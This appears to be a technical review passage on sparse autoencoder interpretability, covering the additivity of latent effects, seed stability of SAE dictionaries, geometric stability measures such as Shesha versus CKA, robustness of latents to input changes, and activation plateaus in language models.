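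The latents had a lower median SAR₁ than the rotations in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the rotations. Some of the other gaps were tiny. For number comparison in Mistral, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the latents had a lower SAR₁ than the typical rotation on only 54 per cent of prompts.

The later layers are the same in both conditions of the control, so their near-linearity can't be the whole explanation. The choice of directions matters too. But the mixtures also differ from the latents in a way the paper does not discuss. For example, one allowed rotation of three latents produces mixtures that each contain −⅓ of one latent's contribution and ⅔ of each of the others. Removing one mixture leaves the first latent at 4/3 of its original strength and the other two at ⅓. Keeping only that mixture gives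 the first latent a strength of −⅓, and most SAEs never produce negative strengths.

Removing whole latents never creates such states. The average squared size of the disturbance is the same for latents and mixtures, so size alone can't explain the gap. But the model may respond less linearly to activations it would not normally have, which could explain part of the latents' advantage. A fairer comparison might use mixtures that keep every latent between zero and its original strength.

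SAR measures whether the latents' effects on one chosen output add up when researchers remove them, so even a perfect control would not show what the latents mean. A low SAR is a reason to trust sums of effects, but not the labels people give the latents. A latent that responds to both closing brackets and the last words of poems could have perfectly additive effects, while two easily understood latents could have non-additive effects because they form an AND gate.

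### Depth, size and the choice of output

Ma and colleagues compared an early and a late layer for three behaviours in each of the three models. SAR₁ fell from the early layer to the late one in eight of the nine cases. For name copying in Mistral, it dropped from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. SAR₁ also fell in eight of nine cases for the random rotations, so much of the trend may reflect how little computation remains after a late layer, and we can't conclude that late latents are better units than early ones.

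Effects in late layers are not always more additive. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) removed subsets of attention heads from early, middle and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers. This doesn't contradict the SAR results, because the components and the output were different.

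The size of the intervention affects SAR₁ as well. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings. We would expect this if the model's response is roughly linear over short distances and curves over longer ones. SAR₁ also depends on the probability of keeping each latent. By their formula, an AND gate has a SAR₁ of 0.60 if each latent is kept with probability ¼, but 0.14 if each is kept with probability ¾.

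Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied the size of disturbances more directly. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons responsible for over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons gradually from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse. The contributions of most later components they tested changed almost linearly over this range and levelled off beyond it. In models with two such neurons, however, disturbing both slightly could move later components by more than the sum of the separate effects, so a linear response to one disturbance doesn't guarantee that the effects of two will add up.

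Measuring later latents instead of the output can introduce interactions that come from the SAE itself. In a common design, the SAE keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents, so a small change can push one below the cutoff and set it to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that removing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 19 to 25 per cent when a latent was reduced by a tenth. Taking the cutoff into account greatly improved predictions of the next layer's latents, but it worsened predictions of the model's output in a test on subject–verb agreement. SAR avoids the cutoff problem because it uses the output.

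The choice of output may also explain some differences between behaviours. Factual recall had a higher SAR₁ than name copying and subject–verb agreement in all three models. But the researchers measured factual recall by the score of a single word and the other two by the difference between two scores. Taking a difference cancels any effect, including an interaction, that changes both scores equally, so the comparison doesn't show that factual recall involves more interaction than subject–verb agreement.

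SAR₁ also depends on the number of latents. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with 6 latents to 0.087 with 20. Scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same number of latents, kind of removal and output.

### Additive effects and accurate reconstruction

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still have latents whose effects interact. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, measuring how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a subset would raise or lower the output. Across prompts, the rate of these mistakes had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with SAR₁, but only −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error. The correlation with SAR₁ is not very surprising, since both quantities reflect errors of the same additive model on the same test subsets. The weak correlation with reconstruction error shows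 that it is a poor substitute for testing the effects directly.

SAR has the opposite limitation, because the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays fixed throughout the experiment and so can't directly increase the score. An SAE that missed half of what the model uses could still have a SAR₁ close to zero.

Features may also interact within the activation, before any later layer acts on it. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the example of "Starbucks", which means more than "star" plus "coffee". An ordinary SAE needs a separate latent for the company to distinguish it from text that only mentions both words. PolySAE adds terms to the decoder that depend on the product of two or three latents' strengths, so "star" and "coffee" together can add a direction that neither adds alone. Across four language models, this improved the accuracy of probes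 trained on the latents by about 8 per cent on average, with similar reconstruction error.

SAR would need a new definition of removal before anyone could apply it to PolySAE. In an ordinary SAE, each latent contributes a fixed vector for a given prompt, but in PolySAE, removing "coffee" also removes the "Starbucks" term it forms with "star", so the contribution of "coffee" depends on whether "star" is still there.

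## Does the same feature come back when the analysis is repeated?

Most studies of SAE latents rely on a single trained dictionary. But an SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, and a different seed may lead to a different dictionary. If a latent corresponds to a feature of the network, and not just to one training run, a second SAE trained on the same activations with another seed should have a matching latent. Seed stability is the degree to which this happens.

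### Comparing two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers first calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in the first dictionary and every direction in the second. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Two latents usually count as the same feature if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between them.

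The result is either the share of pairs that reach the threshold or the mean similarity of all n pairs:

M = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two directions in pair i. Suppose two dictionaries have three latents each, and the matched pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.20. Two of the three pairs count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, and the mean similarity is 0.62.

Very different sets of matches can have the same mean similarity. A mean of 0.80 could come from pairs that all have a similarity of 0.80, in which case every feature is shared, or from a dictionary where two-thirds of the latents match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.40. Chance also raises both numbers somewhat, because the algorithm picks the best of thousands of candidates.

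### How many latents do two runs share?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE with a similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents per SAE, 42 per cent were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, 30 per cent were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

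Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

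Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that much higher consistency is possible with suitable designs and training. They also used Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents per dictionary, and reached a mean similarity of 0.80. Their best results came from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number k of latents active.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues report mean similarity rather than the fraction of features shared, and they compare only decoder directions. They also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Their dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, who had found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Still, the reply shows that 30 per cent is not a fixed limit. The most frequently active features were the most consistent. Latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had a mean similarity of 0.51, compared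 with 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 per million.

Song and colleagues also explain why agreement is possible in principle. Suppose each activation uses at most k latents, and every set of 2k directions in the dictionary is linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Then no activation can have two different codes, because subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. With enough varied examples, two dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents.

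Real SAEs do not reproduce activations exactly, and the theorem requires 940,800 examples for 16 latents and k = 3, and more than any dataset contains for a realistic SAE. Fewer may be enough in practice. In a test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs came very close to the true directions (0.97) after training on 50,000 examples.

Another test shows that runs can learn different latents even when real features exist and the SAEs find them. With 160 latents for 80 true features, mean similarity was 0.95 between latents and true features but only 0.77 between runs. Several different latents could match the same feature well, and runs ended up with different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the dictionaries were too small to represent every feature, and similarity fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

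### Which latents come back?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a direction whose similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs had such a direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. They found that 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable.

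Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a group of stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's prediction of the next token than removing a group of unstable ones four times as large. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so the unstable group did less damage when removed even though it was active more often in total.

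Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, for example to words that start with "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Stable latents more often responded to phrases and their function, for example to "no longer" and similar negations.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Measuring stability therefore provides information that description scores do not.

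The design of the SAE makes a large difference:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. The older penalty design is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK, but Song and colleagues found TopK more stable. This may be partly because many latents in Song and colleagues' penalty SAEs were almost never active, which lowered their mean stability.

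Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success pooling the latents of several runs, keeping the most reproducible ones and briefly training the combined dictionary. This dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had fewer unstable latents, but building it required training several SAEs first.

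### The same plane with different axes

Two dictionaries can contain the same information and still match poorly. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with two perpendicular axes, and another uses the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. Each axis then has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with its counterpart, although both pairs span the same plane. A threshold of 0.7 would accept these matches, while 0.75 would reject both. In four dimensions, the second SAE could use four perpendicular axes that are each an equal mixture of the original four, with some signs reversed. No similarity then exceeds 0.5, so the SAEs share no latents at either threshold, even though they span the same space.

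The data determine whether SAE training favours one pair of axes. If most activations in the plane lie along the first pair, each of these needs only one active latent with that pair but two with the turned pair, so sparsity favours the first. If the activations point equally in all directions, neither pair has an advantage, and the seed may determine which pair the SAE learns.

A circular feature, such as the time of year, could cause this kind of ambiguity. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the SAEs can slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with many latents, each active in a small region. Nothing determines where the regions begin, so two runs can divide the circle differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same behaviour, called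 tiling, for other shapes that need more than one dimension.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The unstable latents of GPT-2 show a similar pattern. They occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main axes of the unstable latents in one run describe the unstable latents of another run almost as well as that run's own axes do. However, they still occupy the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, far more than a plane, and two regions that large would overlap a good deal anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity of axes may not explain every unstable latent.

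### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if retraining an SAE produces the same dictionary, the new SAE may describe the same activation differently. In the earlier example with three latents, two different codes reproduced the same activation exactly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents.

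They also measured the effect in Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. The mean similarity between dictionaries was 0.81, close to the figure Song and colleagues reported. But after the latents were matched, the overlap between the sets of active ones was only 0.40 (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either), so for a typical activation about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same.

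Allowing latents to have negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40, but made reconstruction slightly worse. A dictionary then no longer needs separate latents for opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues also tried a more powerful encoder, which made the codes almost perfectly stable on artificial data but reduced the overlap to 0.38 on Pythia's activations.

### Predicting stability from a single run

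Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict from one run which latents are stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and three seeds for each sparsity level. After a billion tokens, 64 per cent of the latents were stable in SAEs with 64 active at a time, 56 per cent in those with 128, and only 3.4 per cent in those with 256.

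In that last setting, 69 per cent of the latents were never active, and only about 16 per cent of the others were stable. Lim and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possible cause is that sparsity no longer does much to narrow down the choice of dictionary. With k = 256, the condition for unique codes requires every set of 512 directions to be linearly independent, and 512 is the most that can be independent in Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional activation space.

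With 64 active latents, six statistics from a single run predicted stability with a score of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, at 0.816. How often a latent was active scored only 0.610. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M as one fitted on Pythia-160M's own latents.

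Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to offer more freedom to choose different axes. One possible explanation is that any direction in a crowded region would pass the threshold by chance. To test this, they compared when the matched latents were active. The activity of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. The stable latents therefore respond to the same inputs in different runs.

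Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that shared subspaces do not explain their result. But the test covered only latents that already had a match, so it does not count against Gerasimov and colleagues' account of *unstable* latents. Both accounts could be right, each for a different part of the dictionary.

These figures may all be somewhat too high. Lim, Gerasimov, and Paulo and Belrose trained the SAEs within each study on the same data in the same order, which probably makes the SAEs easier to match.

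### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met the strict criterion for a shared feature rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But with 40 active latents, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size.

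They also tested whether adding a latent's direction to the activations pushed the model's output towards the expected topic. The success rate rose from 6.3 per cent without the penalty to 13 per cent with it. But they tested only latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, compared with 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If we count the other 115 as failures, the rate with the penalty falls to 8 per cent.

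Without the penalty, fewer than 10 per cent of decoder directions reached a similarity of 0.7. Lim and colleagues found 64 per cent of latents to be stable in the same model and at the same layer. The studies used different dictionary sizes and training procedures, so a stability figure describes the whole training setup and not just the network.

Other proposals change how an SAE learns. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the latents a fixed order during training, so their arrangement can vary less between runs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each latent until it is active at a target rate. The paper proves that a simplified version of this method recovers the true features if the data follow its statistical model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method was more consistent than TopK, but the older penalty design beat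 it in three of four comparisons.

Training on more data also makes an SAE's latents more reproducible, though reconstruction can be good with much less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction with the smaller amounts was close to the reference, but the share of strictly matched latents was only 2 per cent at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million.

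These runs may have been easier to match than runs with different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that smaller and larger datasets eventually lead to the same features, but only by assuming that all the best solutions share one set of features. If several dictionaries are equally good, adding data will not single one out.

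### Feature splitting and absorption

Dictionaries can also differ in how finely they split a feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting by training a probe that can use only one latent, then one that can use two. If the second probe is much better at recognising words that start with L, the SAE has probably split the "starts with L" feature.

Absorption is a related problem in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents the general feature there. For example, an SAE might have one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the "lion" latent also includes the L direction, the SAE can represent "lion" with one fewer active latent, but the L latent then doesn't activate on that word. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

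Absorption can make the same feature look different in two runs. Suppose the L and "lion" directions are perpendicular, and the word "lion" has strength 2 on the L direction and 1 on the "lion" direction. One run keeps the directions separate, while the other combines them in its "lion" latent. The two "lion" latents then have a similarity of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, and fail to match.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active, whereas their dictionaries agreed more across seeds when fewer were active.

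In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that splitting is mostly a temporary effect of dictionary size and sparsity. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of a fixed set of features, called atoms, and prove that under certain conditions even a dictionary too small to hold every atom will recover the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should then keep those atoms and add rarer ones.

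Researchers tested whether the same features come back by using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15 per cent were shared.

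Some broad features disappeared and then came back, as the theory predicts. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent for the letter "a" responded to 96 per cent of the test items beginning with "ab". The corresponding latent in the SAE with 2,048 latents responded to only 24 per cent, because a separate "ab" latent had taken over. At the largest sizes, a general "a" latent returned. The dip in response rate also went away when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones.

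This remedy conflicts with the finding that more active latents made runs with different seeds agree less. An intermediate number may be best, since Song and colleagues found that both too few and too many active latents reduced consistency.

### What does an unstable latent tell us?

A latent that appears in only one run depends on the seed as well as the network, so that run alone is not enough evidence to call it a feature of the network. But its absence from a second run does not show that it is meaningless. The second dictionary may have had too few latents to include it, merged it with another feature, or represented the same region with different directions.

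Instability doesn't settle whether the network has a definite set of features. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, the true features were definite, yet dictionaries of the wrong size still disagreed. Stability doesn't settle the question either, because all the SAEs in a comparison are trained to favor sparsity and could make the same mistake. The control with random weights makes it unlikely that stability comes from the method alone, and the matches between different text collections suggest that it doesn't come only from the choice of data. But a pattern can recur in the activations without affecting the model's output. Lim and colleagues point out that their matched latents respond to the same inputs but may not play the same causal role, which would take interventions to test.

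A single direction is still a reasonable unit to study if it keeps coming back across runs. When only the subspace comes back, measuring the complexity or effect of one latent means measuring an axis that another run might not have chosen. In the example of the plane, the effect of removing one axis depends on which pair of axes the SAE found, but removing the whole plane has the same effect for both pairs.

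## Does a representation keep its structure when it is disturbed?

Retraining an SAE from another seed tests whether a latent depends on the SAE's random initialization. We can also keep the network and the SAE fixed and disturb something else. If a language model has a latent for rivers, for example, we could replace "river" with "stream" in the input and check whether the latent is still active. We could add noise to the activation and check whether the model still predicts the same next word. Or we could draw a new sample of passages, or use only half of a layer's dimensions, and check whether the representation of the Danube is still closer to that of the Rhine than to that of the Sahara.

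Researchers use "stability" and "robustness" for all of these. A representation can pass one test and fail another, so researchers who claim stability have to state what changed and what stayed the same.

### Distances from half of the dimensions

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, measures how much the distances between inputs depend on which dimensions of a layer we look at. The method, called Shesha, splits the dimensions at random into two halves, A and B. For each half, it builds a table D of the distances between all pairs of inputs, where distance means 1 minus the cosine similarity. It then calculates the rank correlation ρ between the two tables, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order from closest to furthest. The score is the average over many random splits, usually 30:

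S(X) = average of ρ(D(X_A), D(X_B))

X is the representation, with one row for each input and one column for each dimension. Raju's example is small enough to check by hand:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Input 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Input 4 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Dimensions 3 and 4 repeat dimensions 1 and 2, and there are three ways to split the four into halves. Dimensions 1 and 2 give the same distances as 3 and 4, so the correlation is 1. Dimensions 1 and 4 also give the same distances as 2 and 3, so that correlation is 1 too. In the third split, dimensions 1 and 3 make inputs 1 and 2 identical, while dimensions 2 and 4 make inputs 1 and 3 identical, and the correlation between their distances is −½. S, the average of the three correlations, is ½.

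### Why rotation matters to Shesha and not to CKA

A standard way to compare two representations of the same inputs is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each representation, we subtract the mean of every dimension and make a table of the inner products between all pairs of inputs. If the tables are K and L,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables of inner products. Rotating the whole activation space preserves the lengths of the activations and the angles between them, so the inner products stay the same and the CKA between the original and rotated versions is 1.

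Shesha is computed from a single representation and depends on the choice of axes. A rotation mixes the dimensions, so each half contains different information. When Raju rotates the example in the plane of dimensions 1 and 3, S falls from ½ to ⅙. We can also rewrite the example using just two principal components without losing information, but S becomes −½ because the only possible split puts one component in each half. CKA with the original is 1 in both cases.

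This dependence on the axes is useful to someone who plans to remove some of a layer's dimensions or train probes on a subset of them, but less useful for most interpretability questions. A linear probe that can use the whole activation has access to the same information before and after a rotation, so a low Shesha score is no reason to distrust the probe.

### Are stability and similarity unrelated?

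Raju calculated both measures for 2,463 configurations from seven domains, including language, images, proteins and brain recordings. Most of these were not separate models. The language configurations, for example, came from four models, whose representations Raju altered in ways such as adding noise, dropping dimensions and compressing them. Raju then used CKA to measure how closely each altered version resembled reference versions, including the unaltered one.

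The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported a correlation of −0.01 between stability and similarity and took this as strong evidence that they are distinct properties. The later version puts the emphasis on separate figures for different kinds of configuration:

| Configurations | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, random projection or a selection of dimensions | 1,278 | +0.75 |
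| Original or normalised | 237 | +0.33 |
| Compression to principal components | 948 | −0.47 |
| All together | 2,463 | −0.01 |

The data are nearly the same in both versions. The first version already noted that opposite trends cancel, using a slightly different grouping, but still treated the combined correlation as its main result. The later version moves that correlation to an appendix and explains that it depends on how many configurations of each kind the experimenter includes. With far fewer compressed representations, the combined correlation would probably have been positive. A correlation between two measures therefore depends partly on which objects someone chose to measure, and a value near zero can result from two strong but opposite relationships.

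Raju also reinterpreted another experiment, in which removing the largest principal component from artificial data cut CKA from 1 to 0.27 but Shesha only from 0.98 to 0.96. CKA compared the damaged representation with the original, whereas Shesha only measured whether two halves of the damaged one agreed with each other. Raju first concluded that Shesha captures structure that CKA misses, but accepts in the later version that these are different questions.

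The first version's claim that stability predicts how well a model responds to steering has a similar problem. The high correlations, 0.89 to 0.96, came from a variant of Shesha that uses the task's labels. The ordinary score did not significantly predict steering on either real dataset, and the later version makes no claim about steering.

### A strong image model with a low score

Raju also measured the stability of 170 image models from 36 families on six datasets, and compared it with an estimate of how well each model's features transfer to a new task. On three datasets, DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, ranked first or second for transfer and last or next to last for stability. But on satellite images, it was among the most stable families. Its successor, DINOv3, had higher average stability (0.72 against 0.49) but lower average transfer. Across the 35 families other than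 DINOv2, the correlation between stability and transfer was weakly positive and not significant, so there was no general trade-off.

DINOv2's low stability seems to have done it little harm. For each model, Raju trained 100 probes on random halves of the dimensions and measured how much their accuracy varied. DINOv2 was the least stable of the 36 families on both CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a set of flower images, yet it had the fourth-smallest variation on the first and the smallest on the second. Across all models, higher stability was associated with less variation on five of the six datasets after Raju controlled for transfer, but transfer predicted the variation more consistently than stability did.

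Stability across dimensions also did not predict robustness to changes in the input. When Raju tested the models on corrupted photographs, the more stable models lost slightly more of their estimated transfer performance on CIFAR-10 (a correlation of 0.26), and there was no clear relationship on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset.

### Do SAE latents survive a change of input?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether latents that activate on certain texts also activate on similar new ones. They used an SAE with a million latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that activate the latent its sensitivity. Most latents had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents that scored as easy to interpret on an automated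 test, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth.

Poor writing by GPT doesn't explain these failures. When people compared 62 of the passages that failed to activate a latent with passages that did, they judged 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83 per cent for genuine activating passages. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since a more specific latent may have activated instead. A latent may also track something narrower than readers infer from a handful of examples.

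Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity. However, Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were rarely active or that often stopped responding when the passages were shortened. This removed about half of the latents in SAEs with 65,000 but 79 per cent in those with a million, so the comparison covers a much smaller share of the wider SAEs' latents.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token of a short text and compared the most active latents before and after. When they replaced a word with a synonym, 66 to 73 per cent of these latents stayed the same, depending on the SAE. When an algorithm searched for the most disruptive token instead, about 20 to 30 per cent stayed the same. In Gemma 2 9B, the algorithm could also switch off about 90 per cent of the individual latents it targeted.

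Synonyms, by contrast, never switched any of the individually tracked latents on or off. This is consistent with the drop in overlap if synonyms mostly affect weak latents, since the overlap counts a weak latent as much as a strong one. Li and colleagues tracked the five most active and five least active latents for each text, which are unlikely to be close to the cutoff.

Li and colleagues also trained probes on the model's own activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. They conclude that the attacks change the SAE's codes without substantially changing the model's representation. The probe results don't quite establish this, because a probe for one broad property can give the same answer even if much else in the activation has changed. A fairer comparison would test probes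 and latents for the same property.

Sparse codes showed a related weakness on images before anyone applied them to language models. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) found that the codes changed little under random noise but did change under distortions that did not alter the type of object shown.

### Regions where the output barely moves

Researchers can also disturb an activation directly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in a straight line:

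d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F is the rest of the model, α runs from 0 to 1, and d is the distance the final activation has moved. For unrelated prompts, d typically stayed almost flat, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then flattened again. This suggests that activation space has large regions within which the output barely changes. The boundaries between these regions sharpened with training and were sharper in larger models, while untrained models had no such boundaries.

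Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. Two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line, which they interpret to mean that both lie in the same region. Two prompts about a house, ending in "was very" and "was in", gave a sharp jump. But the second pair differs mainly in which words can come next, so the regions may reflect the model's next prediction more than the subject of the text.

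The flat parts, or plateaus, build up gradually. *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattened them a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Holding the attention blocks' output constant made little difference, but doing the same to the feedforward blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus entirely.

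One possible reason for plateaus is superposition, because a network that computes with overlapping features needs to suppress the interference between them while still responding to the features that are present. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by pushing an early activation in a chosen direction until the change in a late layer passed a threshold. They repeated this with mixtures of two directions and fitted an exponent p:

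(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed when each direction is used alone. If p is 2, the model is no more sensitive to the original directions than to their mixtures. If p is higher, a mixture needs a larger push to reach the threshold.

The median p was 2.30 for directions that separate contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.19 for SAE latents. It was about 2 for random directions and principal components. The result for contrasting prompts held in all six language models tested. The preference is small. If both directions have the same threshold, a p of 2.3 means an even mixture needs a push only about 5 per cent larger than either direction alone. The true effect could be bigger, because the directions are only estimates of the model's features.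 In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true ones.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with artificial ones that had similar statistics. They moved along circles through pairs of activations and measured how much the next few layers stretched each part of the circle. Pairs of real activations usually had a barrier between them, a stretch where a small step led to a large change, while pairs of artificial activations usually did not. Barrier height alone distinguished the two kinds of pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

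In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate regions. Finlayson and colleagues used these regions to steer the model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the most stable part of the neighbouring region. On general web text, the model then produced a Chinese token 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but because it comes from an intervention, it is evidence that the regions affect the model's behaviour.

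### Does stability show that a feature means something?

A latent that is always active at the same strength would be unaffected by any change of input, but it would carry no information. A representation can also have high geometric stability without a network having learned anything. Raju generated five random numbers for each of 200 inputs, mapped them randomly into 64 dimensions, and added a little noise. The result had a Shesha score of 0.90. Rotating it to its principal axes lowered the score to −0.01, even though the distances between the inputs stayed the same.

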